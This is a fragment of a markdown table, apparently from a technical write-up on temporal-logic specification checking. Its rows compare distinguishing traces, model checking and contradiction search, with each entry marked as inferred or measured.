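| Distinguishing traces, if a correct candidate exists | catches it if the user answers correctly (inferred) | same (inferred) | same (inferred) | same (inferred) |
| Model checking on a correct design | only if the formula fails (inferred) | only if the formula fails (inferred) | locates an added G or X if the formula fails (measured) | only if the formula fails (inferred) |
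| Search for contradictions | only if it creates a conflict (inferred) | only if it creates a conflict (inferred) | only if it creates a conflict (inferred) | only if it creates a conflict (inferred) |
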